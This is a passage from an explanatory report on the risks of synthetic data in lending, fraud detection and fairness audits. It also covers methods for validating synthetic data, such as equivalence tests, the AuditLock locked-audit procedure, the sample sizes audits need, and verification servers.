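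By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two tables. That month, Kaggle removed a third dataset, of photographs that supposedly showed people with strokes but included film stars. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Barnett's scientific objections had no effect, and that Kaggle acted after a dental journal complained that the dataset infringed its copyright. The stroke table was still online. A preprint that month justified using the table by saying that more than 100 research articles had already used it. The preprint took that figure from Barnett's work explaining why the data should not be trusted.

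## Consequences in lending

Lenders use data about past borrowers to decide whom to accept, what interest to charge and how much money to set aside for losses. If synthetic records distort that data, a lender can lose money or turn away people who would have repaid.

Lenders can use synthetic records in four main ways. They can train scorecards, which are models that predict an applicant's risk of default, and they can add synthetic frauds to a fraud detector's training data, as in the oversampling experiments described earlier. They can also test a lending model for discrimination on synthetic borrowers when their own files don't record race or sex, and try out new products on simulated customers.

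Most borrowers repay, so a scorecard depends on a small number of defaults and sometimes on small groups with unusual risks. A lender's reserves also depend on how many borrowers default at once. For a fraud detector, the timing of transactions may matter most.

### A small group of risky borrowers

Suppose 1% of a lender's borrowers default at a rate of 40% and the other 99% at a rate of 3%. The overall default rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 3% = 3.37%. A generator that drops the small group and reproduces everyone else perfectly produces data with a default rate of 3.00%.

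If the lender has £1 billion of loans, spread evenly over its borrowers, and loses half of each defaulted balance, its expected loss is £16.85 million. The synthetic data gives £15 million, which is £1.85 million too low.

A scorecard trained on the synthetic borrowers can't identify the risky group, because its training data includes no one like them. If it predicts a 3% risk for them too, the lender will charge them 1.5% of the balance to cover losses that average 20%. On the £10 million lent to this group, the charge brings in £0.15 million and the losses are £2 million, which accounts for the missing £1.85 million.

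The error can grow once the lender uses the scorecard. Competitors with better data will refuse these borrowers or charge them more, so more of them will come to the lender that can't identify them. If their share rises from 1% to 5%, the expected loss on £1 billion is £24.25 million, but the scorecard still predicts £15 million.

A generator can also cause wrongful refusals by blending the group with similar borrowers instead of dropping it. For example, it might spread the group's defaults evenly over the 10% of borrowers who most resemble the group. The overall default rate would still be 3.37%, but everyone in that 10% would appear to have a 6.7% risk of default. A lender that refuses applicants with a risk above 5% would turn away nine safe applicants for every risky one.

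### Defaults that come together

Reserves depend on how bad a single year can get. Suppose the lender's default rate is 2% in nine years out of ten and 15.7% in a downturn, so the average is again 3.37%. The downturn year costs £78.5 million. A generator that draws each borrower independently and ignores the year gives a rate of about 3.37% in every simulated year. With 10,000 loans of equal size, the rate would exceed 4% in fewer than one simulated year in a thousand. A lender that prepared for a 4% year would set aside £20 million, about a quarter of what the downturn costs.

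Nothing is wrong with the individual borrowers in this synthetic data. As *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) puts it, the clustering of defaults under common economic stress determines the tail risk of a portfolio, even when the individual default probabilities are well estimated. Bank regulation deals with clustering through a formula based on Vasicek's model:

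stressed default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)).

Here p is the average default rate, ρ is the correlation between the values of different borrowers' assets, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the default rate that a large portfolio exceeds in only one year out of a thousand. If we treat all borrowers as alike, the example gives these figures:

| Default rate p | Correlation ρ | Stressed default rate |
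|---|---|---|
| 3.37% | 0 | 3.4% |
| 3.37% | 0.05 | 12.1% |
| 3.37% | 0.15 | 24.6% |
| 3.00% | 0.15 | 22.9% |

Losing the risky group lowers the stressed rate by less than two percentage points. Getting the correlation wrong can halve it.

Testers can rarely check the correlation against real loans. According to *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026), lenders usually have too few default statistics to estimate joint default probabilities with reasonable accuracy, so every model of portfolio risk relies on assumptions that are hard to justify. Ten years of a lender's records may include only one downturn. If the records cover only good years, the held-out loans do too, and a generator with no information about bad years can match them perfectly.

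*Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) estimates the average loss in the worst cases for 1,000 loans with a 2% default rate. The choice of model for how defaults cluster affected this estimate more than uncertainty about the parameters within each model did. According to the paper, Gaussian copulas also typically underestimate how often extreme losses occur together.

Correlations can also change, and they tend to rise under stress, when a lender most needs them to be right. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025), which covers investments rather than loans, therefore recommends testing whether a generator reproduces correlations that vary over time.

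### Applicants who never got a loan

A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have. This gap in the data is an inherited fault, and a faithful generator reproduces it.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants have missed a payment, and 15% of those 2,000 would default on a new loan. Loan officers accept 200 of them who make a good impression, of whom 5% default, and reject the other 1,800. The officers accept all 8,000 remaining applicants, of whom 3% default. In the loan file, a missed payment therefore seems to raise the risk of default only from 3% to 5%.

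A generator fitted to this file learns the same 5% default rate, and so does a scorecard trained on its output. If the lender then replaces the officers with the scorecard and accepts everyone whose predicted default risk is below 6%, it will expect 100 defaults among the 2,000 applicants and get 300. Testing the scorecard on held-out loans would not reveal the problem, because the officers chose those borrowers too.

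Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with reject inference, which assigns estimated outcomes to rejected applicants. The FCA expert group counts this as synthetic data and warns that "one cannot create information from nothing". It prefers using applicants' records with other lenders where they exist.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) had better evidence than most studies because it used data from a randomised trial that showed how the whole population of borrowers repaid. Reject inference improved scorecards only modestly. Correcting for sampling bias when evaluating a scorecard was much more promising.

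A lender can collect similar evidence by accepting some applicants at random. In the example, 200 random acceptances from the rejected group would produce about 32 defaults, a rate of 16% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The lender would then know that 5% was far too low. Some of the loans would lose money, which a lender might reasonably treat as the cost of the test.

### DAISYnt, an early test suite for credit data

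Researchers at the University of Bologna and CRIF, a credit information company, built one of the earlier test suites for this kind of data. Visani, Graffi and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Synthetic Data adoption in regulated domains*, called it DAISYnt and tried it on anonymised credit-bureau records. Only 1.49% of the people were "bad payers", so the 138,273 training records contained about 2,060 of them. The team fitted four generators with their default settings. These are some of the scores, where 1 is best:

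| Test | Gaussian copula | CTGAN | CopulaGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between columns | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Which columns predict default | 0 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Overall predictive accuracy | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Predictions for individual borrowers | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty of telling real from synthetic | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

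All four generators did well on correlations, but the Gaussian copula's output showed no agreement with the real data about which columns predict default. A lender that looked only at the first row would have had little reason to prefer one generator to another.

The score for overall accuracy is 1 minus the average loss in the area under the curve. A score of 0.92 therefore means an average loss of 0.08, although Visani and colleagues describe the accuracies as similar. If a scorecard trained on real data reached 0.80, one trained on the synthetic data would reach 0.72, losing more than a quarter of the first scorecard's advantage over guessing (0.50).

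The test of individual predictions compares the two models' predictions for the same held-out people. Two scorecards can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about who is risky, for example if one is too strict with young applicants and the other with the self-employed. At 0.46, the models disagreed often enough that many applicants could have received a different decision.

Visani and colleagues concluded that the synthetic records were private enough to share and could be used for descriptive statistics, but that developing models would require tuned or more powerful generators. Their results don't show how well newer generators would perform on the same records.

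### PaMIR, a benchmark for default prediction

A larger public benchmark appeared in October 2026. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, bring together 19 public datasets with about 1.24 million loans, firms and card accounts, of which 281,766 defaulted. (The team works at zypl.ai, a company that develops generators for credit data, but the study does not evaluate the company's own generators.)

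For synthetic data, PaMIR measures

Δ = AUC(real + synthetic) − AUC(real),

where AUC is the area under the curve on held-out real records. The software divides a dataset into five parts, fits the generator to four of them and tests on the fifth, then repeats this for each part. It also checks whether the generator has reproduced any held-out record exactly. Another 66 figures describe fidelity and related properties, including single columns, correlations, and how easily a classifier tells the real and synthetic records apart.

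Liashkov and colleagues tested these measures on data from 1,000 German borrowers, using two crude generators with known faults. One copied real rows and added a small random error to every value, which preserved the relations between columns but turned category codes into meaningless decimals. The other sampled each column separately, which destroyed the relations between columns.

| Measure | Copied rows with errors | Columns drawn separately |
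|---|---|---|
| Overall quality score | 0.848 | 0.953 |
| Similarity of correlations | 0.988 | 0.888 |
| Similarity of category frequencies | 0.055 | 0.982 |
| AUC of a classifier telling real from synthetic (0.5 is best) | 1.000 | 0.853 |
| Average distance to the nearest real record | 0.22 | 3.42 |

A lender that chose by overall quality would pick the second generator, although a scorecard trained only on its output could learn nothing about who defaults. Even the similarity of correlations was 0.888, because most pairs of columns were only weakly correlated to begin with.

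The team then mixed the output of both generators into the training data until 70% of it was synthetic. The area under the curve fell from 0.767 to 0.744, but the change varied widely between the five parts, and the synthetic rows helped in two of them. This result is weak evidence of harm even for these two generators, and it is no evidence about CTGAN or a diffusion model. PaMIR has no results yet for any generator that a lender would use.

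PaMIR also does not test generators on very low default rates or downturns, both of which matter to lenders. It includes only datasets with a default rate of at least 3%, which would exclude the credit-bureau records in the DAISYnt study. Most of its sources have no dates, so it stores every table in random order and cannot show whether a generator reproduces a downturn.

Its results without synthetic data do show why a lender with a new product would want more records. A loan's outcome may not be known for months or years. Two standard models had an average area under the curve of about 0.60 when trained on fewer than 100 outcomes, and 0.72 and 0.76 when trained on 1,000 to 2,999. The averages cover slightly different sets of loans. A generator fitted to a new product's few outcomes could supply more records, but no new information.

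### Fraud patterns across transactions

A thief with a stolen card number often makes several purchases within minutes. A fraud ring may open many accounts from one device. Neither pattern is visible in a single transaction, so a generator that produces each transaction independently can easily fail to reproduce them.

In *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, Sajja (2026) tested four generators on two public datasets in April 2026. The first has 590,540 online card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and can be used to compare timing. The second has 151,112 purchases, one per account, and includes the device and internet address. One of the generators, TabularARGN from MOSTLY AI, fills in each row one column at a time.

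For each pattern, Sajja calculates a degradation ratio, similar to the held-out ratio described earlier:

distance between real and synthetic data / distance between two random halves of the real data.

A perfect generator would score about 1, but all four did much worse:

| Pattern | CTGAN | TVAE | Gaussian copula | TabularARGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between payments | 30.0 | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
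| Whether short gaps follow short gaps | 40.5 | 5.9 | 75.1 | 60.9 |
| How long a card is active | 35.5 | 38.0 | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| Length of bursts | 32.2 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Velocity rules | 22.9 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 20.1 |
| Average of these five | 32.2 | 24.4 | 39.0 | 36.3 |
| Accounts sharing a device or address | 99.7 | 89.3 | 81.6 | 17.2 |

The usual checks would have given only a partial warning. Fraud detectors trained on real payments reached an area under the curve of 0.903. Those trained on synthetic payments reached 0.806 with TVAE, 0.798 with CTGAN, 0.681 with TabularARGN and 0.523 with the Gaussian copula. A card issuer that considered about 0.8 good enough would still have accepted CTGAN, which had the worst ratio for shared accounts.

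A velocity rule flags a card that does too much in a short time, such as making more than three payments in an hour. In the synthetic data, the share of fraudulent cards that triggered a rule was off by 22 to 25 percentage points on average, calculated by multiplying the ratios by the difference between the real halves. For the three-payments rule, the share was 36 percentage points lower in CTGAN's data than in the real data. An issuer that used the synthetic data to choose its rules might drop this one as nearly useless, even though it would catch a lot of real fraud.

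A large ratio can correspond to a small error, because the difference between two halves of a large dataset may be tiny. The Gaussian copula's ratio of 75.1 corresponds to an error of 0.20 in the correlation between successive gaps, and TVAE's ratio of 5.9 to an error of only 0.016. For the time between payments, a ratio of about 30 corresponds to an error of roughly three days.

Most devices and addresses in the real data are not shared, since there are more than 137,000 different devices, and a similar number of addresses, for 151,112 accounts. A synthetic dataset with no sharing at all would have a shared-device ratio of about 22 at most. Sajja says the generators give almost every device a single account, but this cannot fully explain ratios of 82 to 100, which suggest that three of the generators also linked many unrelated accounts by chance. TabularARGN's ratio of 17.2 is not much better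 than no sharing, so it is weak evidence that this generator learned anything about fraud rings.

The timing results arose because the generators had no access to card numbers, so they could not learn that one card's payments come in a burst. Sajja had to assign the synthetic payments to cards at random afterwards, using the real numbers of payments per card. Sajja regards this as generous to the generators, because it gives them a structure they did not produce. A generator that builds each card's history in order might do much better, but the benchmark does not include one.

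An issuer could catch another of the faults by counting the frauds. With its normal settings, TVAE produced a fraud rate of about 0.03% instead of 3.5%, and Sajja had to request the right number of frauds to correct it.

### Fairness tests on synthetic borrowers

To find out whether a lending model treats groups differently, a tester needs to know who belongs to which group. Many lenders don't record race, and outside auditors may receive no customer data at all. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, propose to fill the gap with synthetic borrowers built from two sources. The lender's file might contain savings, occupation and loan outcomes, while a census table contains occupation and race. In its simplest form, the method draws an occupation, then draws savings and outcome from the lender's data for that occupation, and race from the census data for the same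 occupation:

P(savings, outcome, occupation, race) = P(occupation) × P(savings, outcome | occupation) × P(race | occupation).

The tester then runs the lending model on these borrowers and compares its approvals for two groups. Equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups' approval rates among creditworthy applicants. Disparate impact is one group's overall approval rate divided by the other's.

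Ramineni and colleagues tested the method on three complete datasets that they split in two, so they could compare its estimates with the true values. On 45,222 census records, where the model predicted income, the best version estimated disparate impact by sex to within 0.002. On 1,000 German borrowers, the error was 0.015. Errors for age were larger. The method gives a lender that has no data on sex or race far more information than not testing at all.

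But the formula assumes that race and savings are unrelated among people with the same occupation. Suppose 80% of teachers in group A and 40% in group B have high savings, and a lender approves the teachers with high savings and rejects the rest. The two groups are equally large, so 60% of all teachers in the lender's file have high savings. The method assigns race to the teachers at random, so in the synthetic data both groups have an approval rate of 60% and the disparate impact is 1. The true value is 0.5, so an auditor who relied on the synthetic data would certify a lender that approves teachers in group B half as often as those in group A.

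The two sources can't rule this out, because they are compatible with any approval rate for group B from 20% to 100%, and so with any disparate impact from 0.2 to 5. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work should calculate such bounds. An auditor who reported the whole range would at least know that the lender needs to collect more data.

Privacy protection adds more error. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that fairness measures from synthetic and real data differed by less than 0.1 on average, and describes this as good enough for auditing. But if the measure is a difference in approval rates, an error of 0.1 is 10 percentage points, which could hide serious discrimination or suggest it where there is none.

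As with synthetic patients, 2,000 synthetic borrowers generated from 20 real ones contain no more information than the 20, so testers cannot learn more about a small group by generating more people from it.

Developers can also change the training data to make a lending model fairer. *FairFinGAN* (2026) does this with a generator designed to reduce differences between groups. In one credit-scoring test, a nearest-neighbour model trained on its data had a gap between groups of 4.0 percentage points in favourable decisions, compared with 5.8 for the same model trained on real data. Data from an ordinary CTGAN, which was not designed for fairness, reduced the gap to 0.9 points. A neural network had almost no gap whatever data it was trained on, but its balanced accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. A model that treats nearly everyone alike will look fair even if it is useless for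 lending, so testers should report accuracy and fairness together.

A test can also become circular if the same people define the synthetic customers and the right answer. *Synthetic data to test the effectiveness of a vulnerable persons detection system*, from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, describes an apparently hypothetical bank that tests software for finding vulnerable customers. The developers generate customers from real transactions and use a rule to label some as vulnerable. If the software looks for the behaviour in the rule, it will find these customers, and the bank will learn that the software works as designed, but not whether it finds real vulnerable customers who behave differently.

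### Simulated customers

Some banks now use synthetic people to design and sell products. Wright (2026), in *Banks Send in the Clones*, reports that U.S. Bank tests advertising messages on "synthetic audiences" that represent groups such as wealthy households. JPMorgan Chase generates financial data to simulate markets for risk management and product design.

The consequences of inaccurate synthetic data depend on the decision it informs. If simulated households respond well to an advertisement that real ones ignore, the bank wastes part of a campaign. If simulated households repay a new credit card more reliably than real customers would, the bank may set credit limits too high and leave people with debts they can't pay. A bank can check for the first kind of error cheaply by showing the advertisement to a few hundred real customers, but the second may take years to show up.

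Wright quotes Mudit Gupta of the consulting firm EY, who values synthetic data for testing rare scenarios but warns that it can reproduce historical biases and make them harder to detect. The article gives no figures on how well any bank's simulated customers predict how real customers behave.

Wright also mentions several banks in the FCA's AI Live Testing programme. PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026) lists the programme's uses as payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering and checking identities, so a bank's participation is not evidence that it tests products on simulated customers. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

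### No public case of a loss or a wrongful refusal

There seems to be no public record of a lender that lost money, or wrongly refused an applicant, because it relied on an untested generator. News reports describe a different danger with a similar name, in which criminals invent borrowers to deceive lenders. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Falling for Deepfake Borrowers* (2026) covers machine-generated applicants made to look perfect to automated lending systems. These cases are not evidence about the generators that lenders use themselves.

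The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. A refused applicant cannot tell that a scorecard was trained on synthetic borrowers, and a lender has little reason to publish its mistakes. The lender may also miss them. In the loan-book example, the missing group costs £1.85 million a year, while total losses range from £10 million in a normal year to £78.5 million in a downturn.

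## Deciding before use whether a generator passes

A lender may never notice the losses that a bad generator causes, so the generator should be checked for faults before anyone relies on its synthetic data. Testing for a difference between real and synthetic data isn't enough by itself, because the test can fail to reject a generator that isn't good enough.

### Showing that a difference is small

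An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a tolerance τ, the largest difference acceptable for the planned use. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least τ in either direction, and the generator passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. In practice, the tester calculates a confidence interval for the difference and checks that it lies entirely between −τ and τ.

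The two kinds of test can give opposite answers, as two earlier examples show:

| Example | Tolerance | Test for a difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complication in 2% of 1,000 real and 1% of 1,000 synthetic patients | 0.5 percentage points | Passes (p = 0.07) | Fails (interval from −0.1 to 2.1 points) |
| Blood pressure 0.1 mmHg too high, with a million patients of each kind | 1 mmHg | Fails (p = 0.0004) | Passes (interval from 0.045 to 0.155 mmHg) |

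A small sample makes a bad generator more likely to pass a test for a difference, and it makes a good generator more likely to fail an equivalence test. Even if a generator produced exactly the right share of patients with the complication, the tester would need about 10,000 held-out real patients to give it a 90% chance of passing with this tolerance, assuming an unlimited number of synthetic patients.

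The tolerance has to be based on the decision the data will be used to make. In the earlier loan-book example, a lender had £1 billion of loans and lost half of each defaulted balance. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the default rate would change its expected loss by £0.5 million. If that is the most it can accept, the tolerance is 0.1 points and, by the same calculation, the lender needs about 420,000 held-out loans. A lender with fewer loans has to accept a larger error or do without assurance that the generator meets the tolerance. It should make that choice before seeing the results, because afterwards it could pick a tolerance that its preferred generator meets.

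### A locked audit

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, turn this idea into a procedure for prediction models trained on synthetic data:

1. The data holder writes down the planned use, the generators, the analyses, any subgroups, a tolerance for each analysis, and when anyone will look at the results.
2. The holder divides the real records into one part for fitting generators, another for choosing between them, and an audit sample that stays unopened. All the records of one person or household go into the same part.
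3. Each generator produces its table. The holder trains the same kind of model on the synthetic records and on real ones, and stores digital fingerprints of the plan and the files, so that later changes would show.
4. The holder opens the audit sample and scores both models on every record in it.
5. A generator passes an analysis only if the data show that the gap between the two models is within the tolerance.

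The main measure in their experiments is the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Suppose a patient in the audit sample died. If the model trained on real records had given a 70% risk of death, its loss is 0.3² = 0.09. If the other model had given 60%, its loss is 0.16, and the gap for this patient is 0.07. The average gap over the audit sample is Δ̂, and the generator passes if

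|Δ̂| + h ≤ τ,

where h is the statistical uncertainty. The procedure sets h so that, with a probability of at least 95%, the intervals for all generators and analyses contain the true gaps at once. A generator that fails the rule is put on hold, which may mean that it is bad or only that the audit sample was too small to tell.

The holder must also include a deliberately bad generator, called the negative control, which draws every column separately and so destroys all relations between them. If the control passes, the test can't distinguish good data from bad. This happened with a table of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. On the records used for choosing a generator, the model trained on real data had a Brier loss of 0.0746, and the model trained on the control's data had 0.0788. The tolerance was 0.080, larger than either model's loss. Opoku and Banahene excluded the case. It is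 easy to set the tolerance too high when outcomes are rare, because a model that gives everyone the same low risk already has a small Brier loss.

A control can also fail for the wrong reason. On a table of credit card clients, the control's estimated gap was 0.035, well inside the tolerance of 0.055, and it failed only because h was 0.041. So Opoku and Banahene later tightened the rule to require the lower end of the control's interval to be above the tolerance. When they applied this rule to their earlier cases, none of the five tables from a public machine-learning archive met it.

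The audit also includes a positive control, in which a second sample of real records replaces a synthetic table. If this sample fails, the tolerance is too strict for the size of the audit.

A generator that copied its training records passes the audit, just as it passes the prediction tests described earlier, so the holder has to test privacy separately.

### Two rounds of audits

Opoku and Banahene ran two rounds using rules they had fixed before opening the audit samples. Most of the data came from a US Census Bureau survey, but round 1 also included a table of telescope signals. They trained every generator on 4,000 rows. They trained the learned generators, CTGAN and TVAE, three times each, using the software's default settings and a different random seed each time.

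| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Pennsylvania, Illinois, telescope signals | Ohio, Georgia |
| Prediction models | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, gradient boosting |
| Tolerance | 0.020 | 0.010 and 0.015 |
| Negative control shown to be outside the tolerance | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Second real sample passed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Gaussian copula passed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Each column drawn given the outcome only | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
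| CTGAN and TVAE passed | 1 of 18 fits | 0 of 12 tables |

Only one learned generator passed, a TVAE fit on the telescope data, and its margin was 0.0005. The best learned fit on the Illinois data missed by 0.0003. If the test had required only that the estimated gap be below the tolerance, 7 of the 18 fits in round 1 would have passed. With that many candidates, some fits have small estimated gaps by luck, and the uncertainty h guards against accepting them.

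These results don't show that neural generators fail in general. Opoku and Banahene trained CTGAN and TVAE on 16,000 rows of a different census table, and both met that table's tolerance of 0.060. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers had already seen the audit sample and the tolerance was looser, but it suggests that training on only 4,000 rows was part of the problem. Tuning might also have helped.

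This test favours the copula and the simpler statistical generator because both were built around the outcome that the models had to predict. The copula's passes in round 2 also depended on rounding. To set the tolerance, Opoku and Banahene simulated 200 audits of one real sample against another, found the value that 90% of these audits stayed below, and rounded it up to the next multiple of 0.005. Without the rounding, no candidate would have passed that round.

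That rule gives the smallest tolerance that a perfect generator can be expected to meet, but it doesn't account for how large an error a hospital or lender can accept. An institution would do better to base its tolerance on the decision at stake, then use such a simulation to check whether its audit sample is large enough.

The evidence that the rules came before the audits is also limited. Opoku and Banahene recorded the rules in their own files and had the record publicly time-stamped only after the audits.

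### How many real records an audit needs

The simplest version of the uncertainty h assumes only that the records are independent and that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so that each gap lies between −1 and 1. If the holder looks at the results once, then

h = √(2 ln(2K/α) / n).

Here n is the number of audit records, α is the accepted chance that any of the intervals is wrong, and K is the number of checks, which is the number of generators times the number of analyses. Let η be the margin by which a generator's true gap lies inside the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.06 and the true gap is 0.01, for instance, η is 0.05. The generator passes with a probability of at least 1 − α if h is no more than half the margin, which requires

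n ≥ (8/η²) ln(2K/α).

Suppose a hospital compares seven generators on five analyses, which makes 35 checks, and accepts a 5% chance of error. With a margin of 0.05, the formula gives

n = (8 / 0.0025) × ln(70 / 0.05) = 3,200 × 7.244 ≈ 23,200 records.

The number of records the hospital needs depends far more on the margin than on the number of checks. Halving the margin to 0.025 raises the requirement to about 92,700 records. With only a single check, the hospital would still need about 11,800.

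A hospital with only 2,000 audit records would have an uncertainty of ±0.085. If the tolerance is 0.06, no generator could pass, however good, because h alone exceeds it. The hospital must also withhold audit records from the generator, so a small hospital that enlarges its audit sample has less data left to train the generator.

Rare groups are even harder to audit. If a group makes up 2% of patients, an audit sample of 2,000 contains about 40 of them, and the uncertainty for that group is ±0.60. To collect 23,200 audit records from the group, the hospital would need a sample of more than a million patients.

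Tighter formulas greatly reduce the uncertainty in the overall result. The simple formula allows for gaps anywhere between −1 and 1, but the two models usually agree on most patients. Opoku and Banahene therefore also use bounds that depend on how much the gaps vary. With 16,000 records of a census table, the simple formula gave ±0.032 and the tightest alternative gave between ±0.004 and ±0.013, depending on the generator. If the gaps in the 2,000-record hospital had a standard deviation of 0.13, roughly what the copula's results on the census table imply, one of these bounds would cut the uncertainty from ±0.085 to about ±0.030. About 2,500 records would then give the same precision as 23,200 under the simple formula. The same bound is useless for the 40 patients in the rare group, because it includes a term that becomes very large in small samples.

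These formulas are easy to get wrong. An earlier release of the AuditLock software made the penalty for variation four times too small in one of its bounds. In a simulation with coin flips, intervals that should have missed the true value at most 5% of the time missed it 18.6% of the time. Opoku and Banahene corrected the error and used the corrected version in both rounds.

A hospital also has to count patients instead of readings, so 10,000 blood pressure readings from 50 patients count as 50 audit records. In another simulation, each of 50 groups contained 200 identical records. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 10% of the time when the analysis treated all 10,000 records as independent, but more than 99% of the time when it used one average per group.

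A small hospital can still test one generator on the one analysis it cares about most, accept a larger tolerance, or combine its audit records with those of other hospitals. But a generator that passes on the combined records may work poorly for one hospital's patients. If none of these options is acceptable, the hospital can use the synthetic data to write and test software, where a wrong result does no harm.

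### Why the audit sample can't be used again

The guarantee assumes that neither the generators nor the analyses depend on the audit records. Suppose a developer fails the audit and keeps adjusting the generator and retrying until it passes. The final version may have passed because it is better, or because one of many attempts was lucky on those particular records. Opoku and Banahene simulated independent candidates with 1,000 audit records and intervals sized for a single candidate. With one candidate, the interval contained the true gap 99.5% of the time. With 100 candidates, all the intervals contained their true gaps only 49% of the time, and with 1,000 candidates, almost never.

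Planned changes require comparatively little extra data. If the holder lists ten permitted adjustments before the audit, the number of checks in the formula rises from 35 to 350, and the required sample rises from about 23,200 to 30,600. The guarantee then covers whichever listed adjustment the developer picks after seeing the results, but not unlisted ones.

Repeated use can also reveal the audit data. Opoku and Banahene imagine an analyst who knows which people are in the audit sample but not their outcomes, and who can request averages over the sample. Each query combines the outcomes in a different random pattern, and each answer narrows down what the outcomes could be. With 400 people, a standard method recovered 84% of the outcomes after 200 queries and all of them after 400. A better method needed only about 240. The analyst could then submit a model that looks up the right answer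 for everyone in the audit sample, which would pass the audit but be worthless for new patients.

Making the answers less precise helps more than only counting the queries. In at least 19 of 20 trials, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3/√n stopped the better method from recovering all the outcomes, even with more queries than people. An attacker could still recover some of them. The noise is less than a third of the largest ordinary sampling error such an average can have, so an honest analyst would lose little accuracy.

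### Rerunning an analysis on the real data

A locked audit requires the holder to name the analyses in advance, but researchers often don't know which analyses they will run until they have explored the data. With a verification server, the holder releases synthetic records first and analyses are checked later. The real records stay on a protected computer. A researcher develops an analysis on the synthetic records and submits it to the server, which runs it on both datasets and reports how much the results differ. A related system, called a validation server, runs the researcher's program on the real data and returns the result.

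The US Census Bureau uses the second arrangement for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a synthetic file based on a survey of household income. Researchers run their programs on the synthetic file, then ask the Bureau's staff to run them on the confidential data. The staff review the output for privacy before releasing it. The Japanese education platform described earlier works similarly, and the real data did not confirm most of the findings there.

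A verification server can protect privacy by adding noise to its report. Suppose a researcher finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg in the synthetic data and wants to know whether the real effect is between 3 and 7. The server could divide 2,500 real patients at random into 25 groups of 100, estimate the effect in each, and count how many estimates fall in that range. One patient can change the count by at most one, so noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives differential privacy with ε = 1. If the server reports 22, the researcher has good support for the finding. However, estimates from 100 patients vary much more than an estimate from all 2,500, so the count may be low even when the finding is right.

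These servers check a single finding after somebody has made it, whereas an audit helps people decide whether to rely on a synthetic file for a stated purpose. The servers are better for open-ended research because nobody has to predict the analysis. But a researcher will never submit an effect that the generator has erased, because it doesn't appear in the synthetic data. A doctor exploring the earlier genotype example would see no effect of treatment and would probably not investigate further. Every answer also reduces privacy, so the data holder has to limit the number of requests.

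### If an analysis can be checked, why not share its result?

Kulynych and colleagues raise a problem for anyone who wants to validate synthetic data before sharing them:

1. To know that an analysis gives the right result on synthetic data, somebody has to compare it with the result from the real data.
2. Only the data holder can do this before release, and only for analyses the holder knows about.
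3. For those analyses, the holder already has the real results and could share them instead.
4. So when the holder can check an analysis, the recipient doesn't need synthetic data for it. When the recipient does need synthetic data, because nobody knows the analysis yet, the holder can't check it.

One reply is that premise 1 is too strong, because mathematics can sometimes extend a test of simple quantities to a more complex analysis. Kulynych and colleagues cite Zhou and others, who show that if the small tables of a synthetic dataset are close to the real ones, a logistic regression trained on it can't have a much larger loss than one trained on the real data. Some generators also come with guarantees. For example, MST and AIM are designed to preserve chosen tables of a few variables, so everything an analyst can calculate from those tables is valid without a separate check. This reply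 works for simple analyses, but such bounds are hard to derive for a neural network or a survival model, and diffusion models and GANs have no such guarantees.

A second reply is that the first two premises are true, but a shared result can't fully replace synthetic records. A bank that receives the coefficients of a fraud model can use that model, but it can't look at examples, find mistakes in its own code or try another design. With synthetic records, it can do all three. However, the check covered only the original model. The bank's new design may rely on a pattern that the generator lost, so that design needs its own check.

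Verification and validation servers avoid premise 2 because the check comes after researchers have explored the synthetic data. This is probably the best answer for research, but it changes what the synthetic data are for. Researchers use them to decide what to ask, then draw their conclusions from the real data.

The problem also arises only when data is shared. A card issuer that adds synthetic frauds to its own training set has the real data and wants a better detector, so there is no real result it could use instead. It only has to test whether the detector performs better on held-out transactions.

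Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend synthetic data as a private substitute for real data only when the intended analyses are few and known in advance. Their argument is strongest for broad schemes such as the European Health Data Space. It is weaker where a wrong result does little harm, and they consider exploratory work reasonable as long as everyone knows the findings may be false.

### Accuracy for many analyses destroys privacy

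A data holder cannot escape the dilemma with a generator that gets nearly every analysis right, because such a generator would not protect privacy. Anyone who can get sufficiently accurate answers to too many questions about a dataset can work out the records of the people in it. Kulynych and colleagues call this the fundamental law of information recovery, and it applies to synthetic data as well as published tables.

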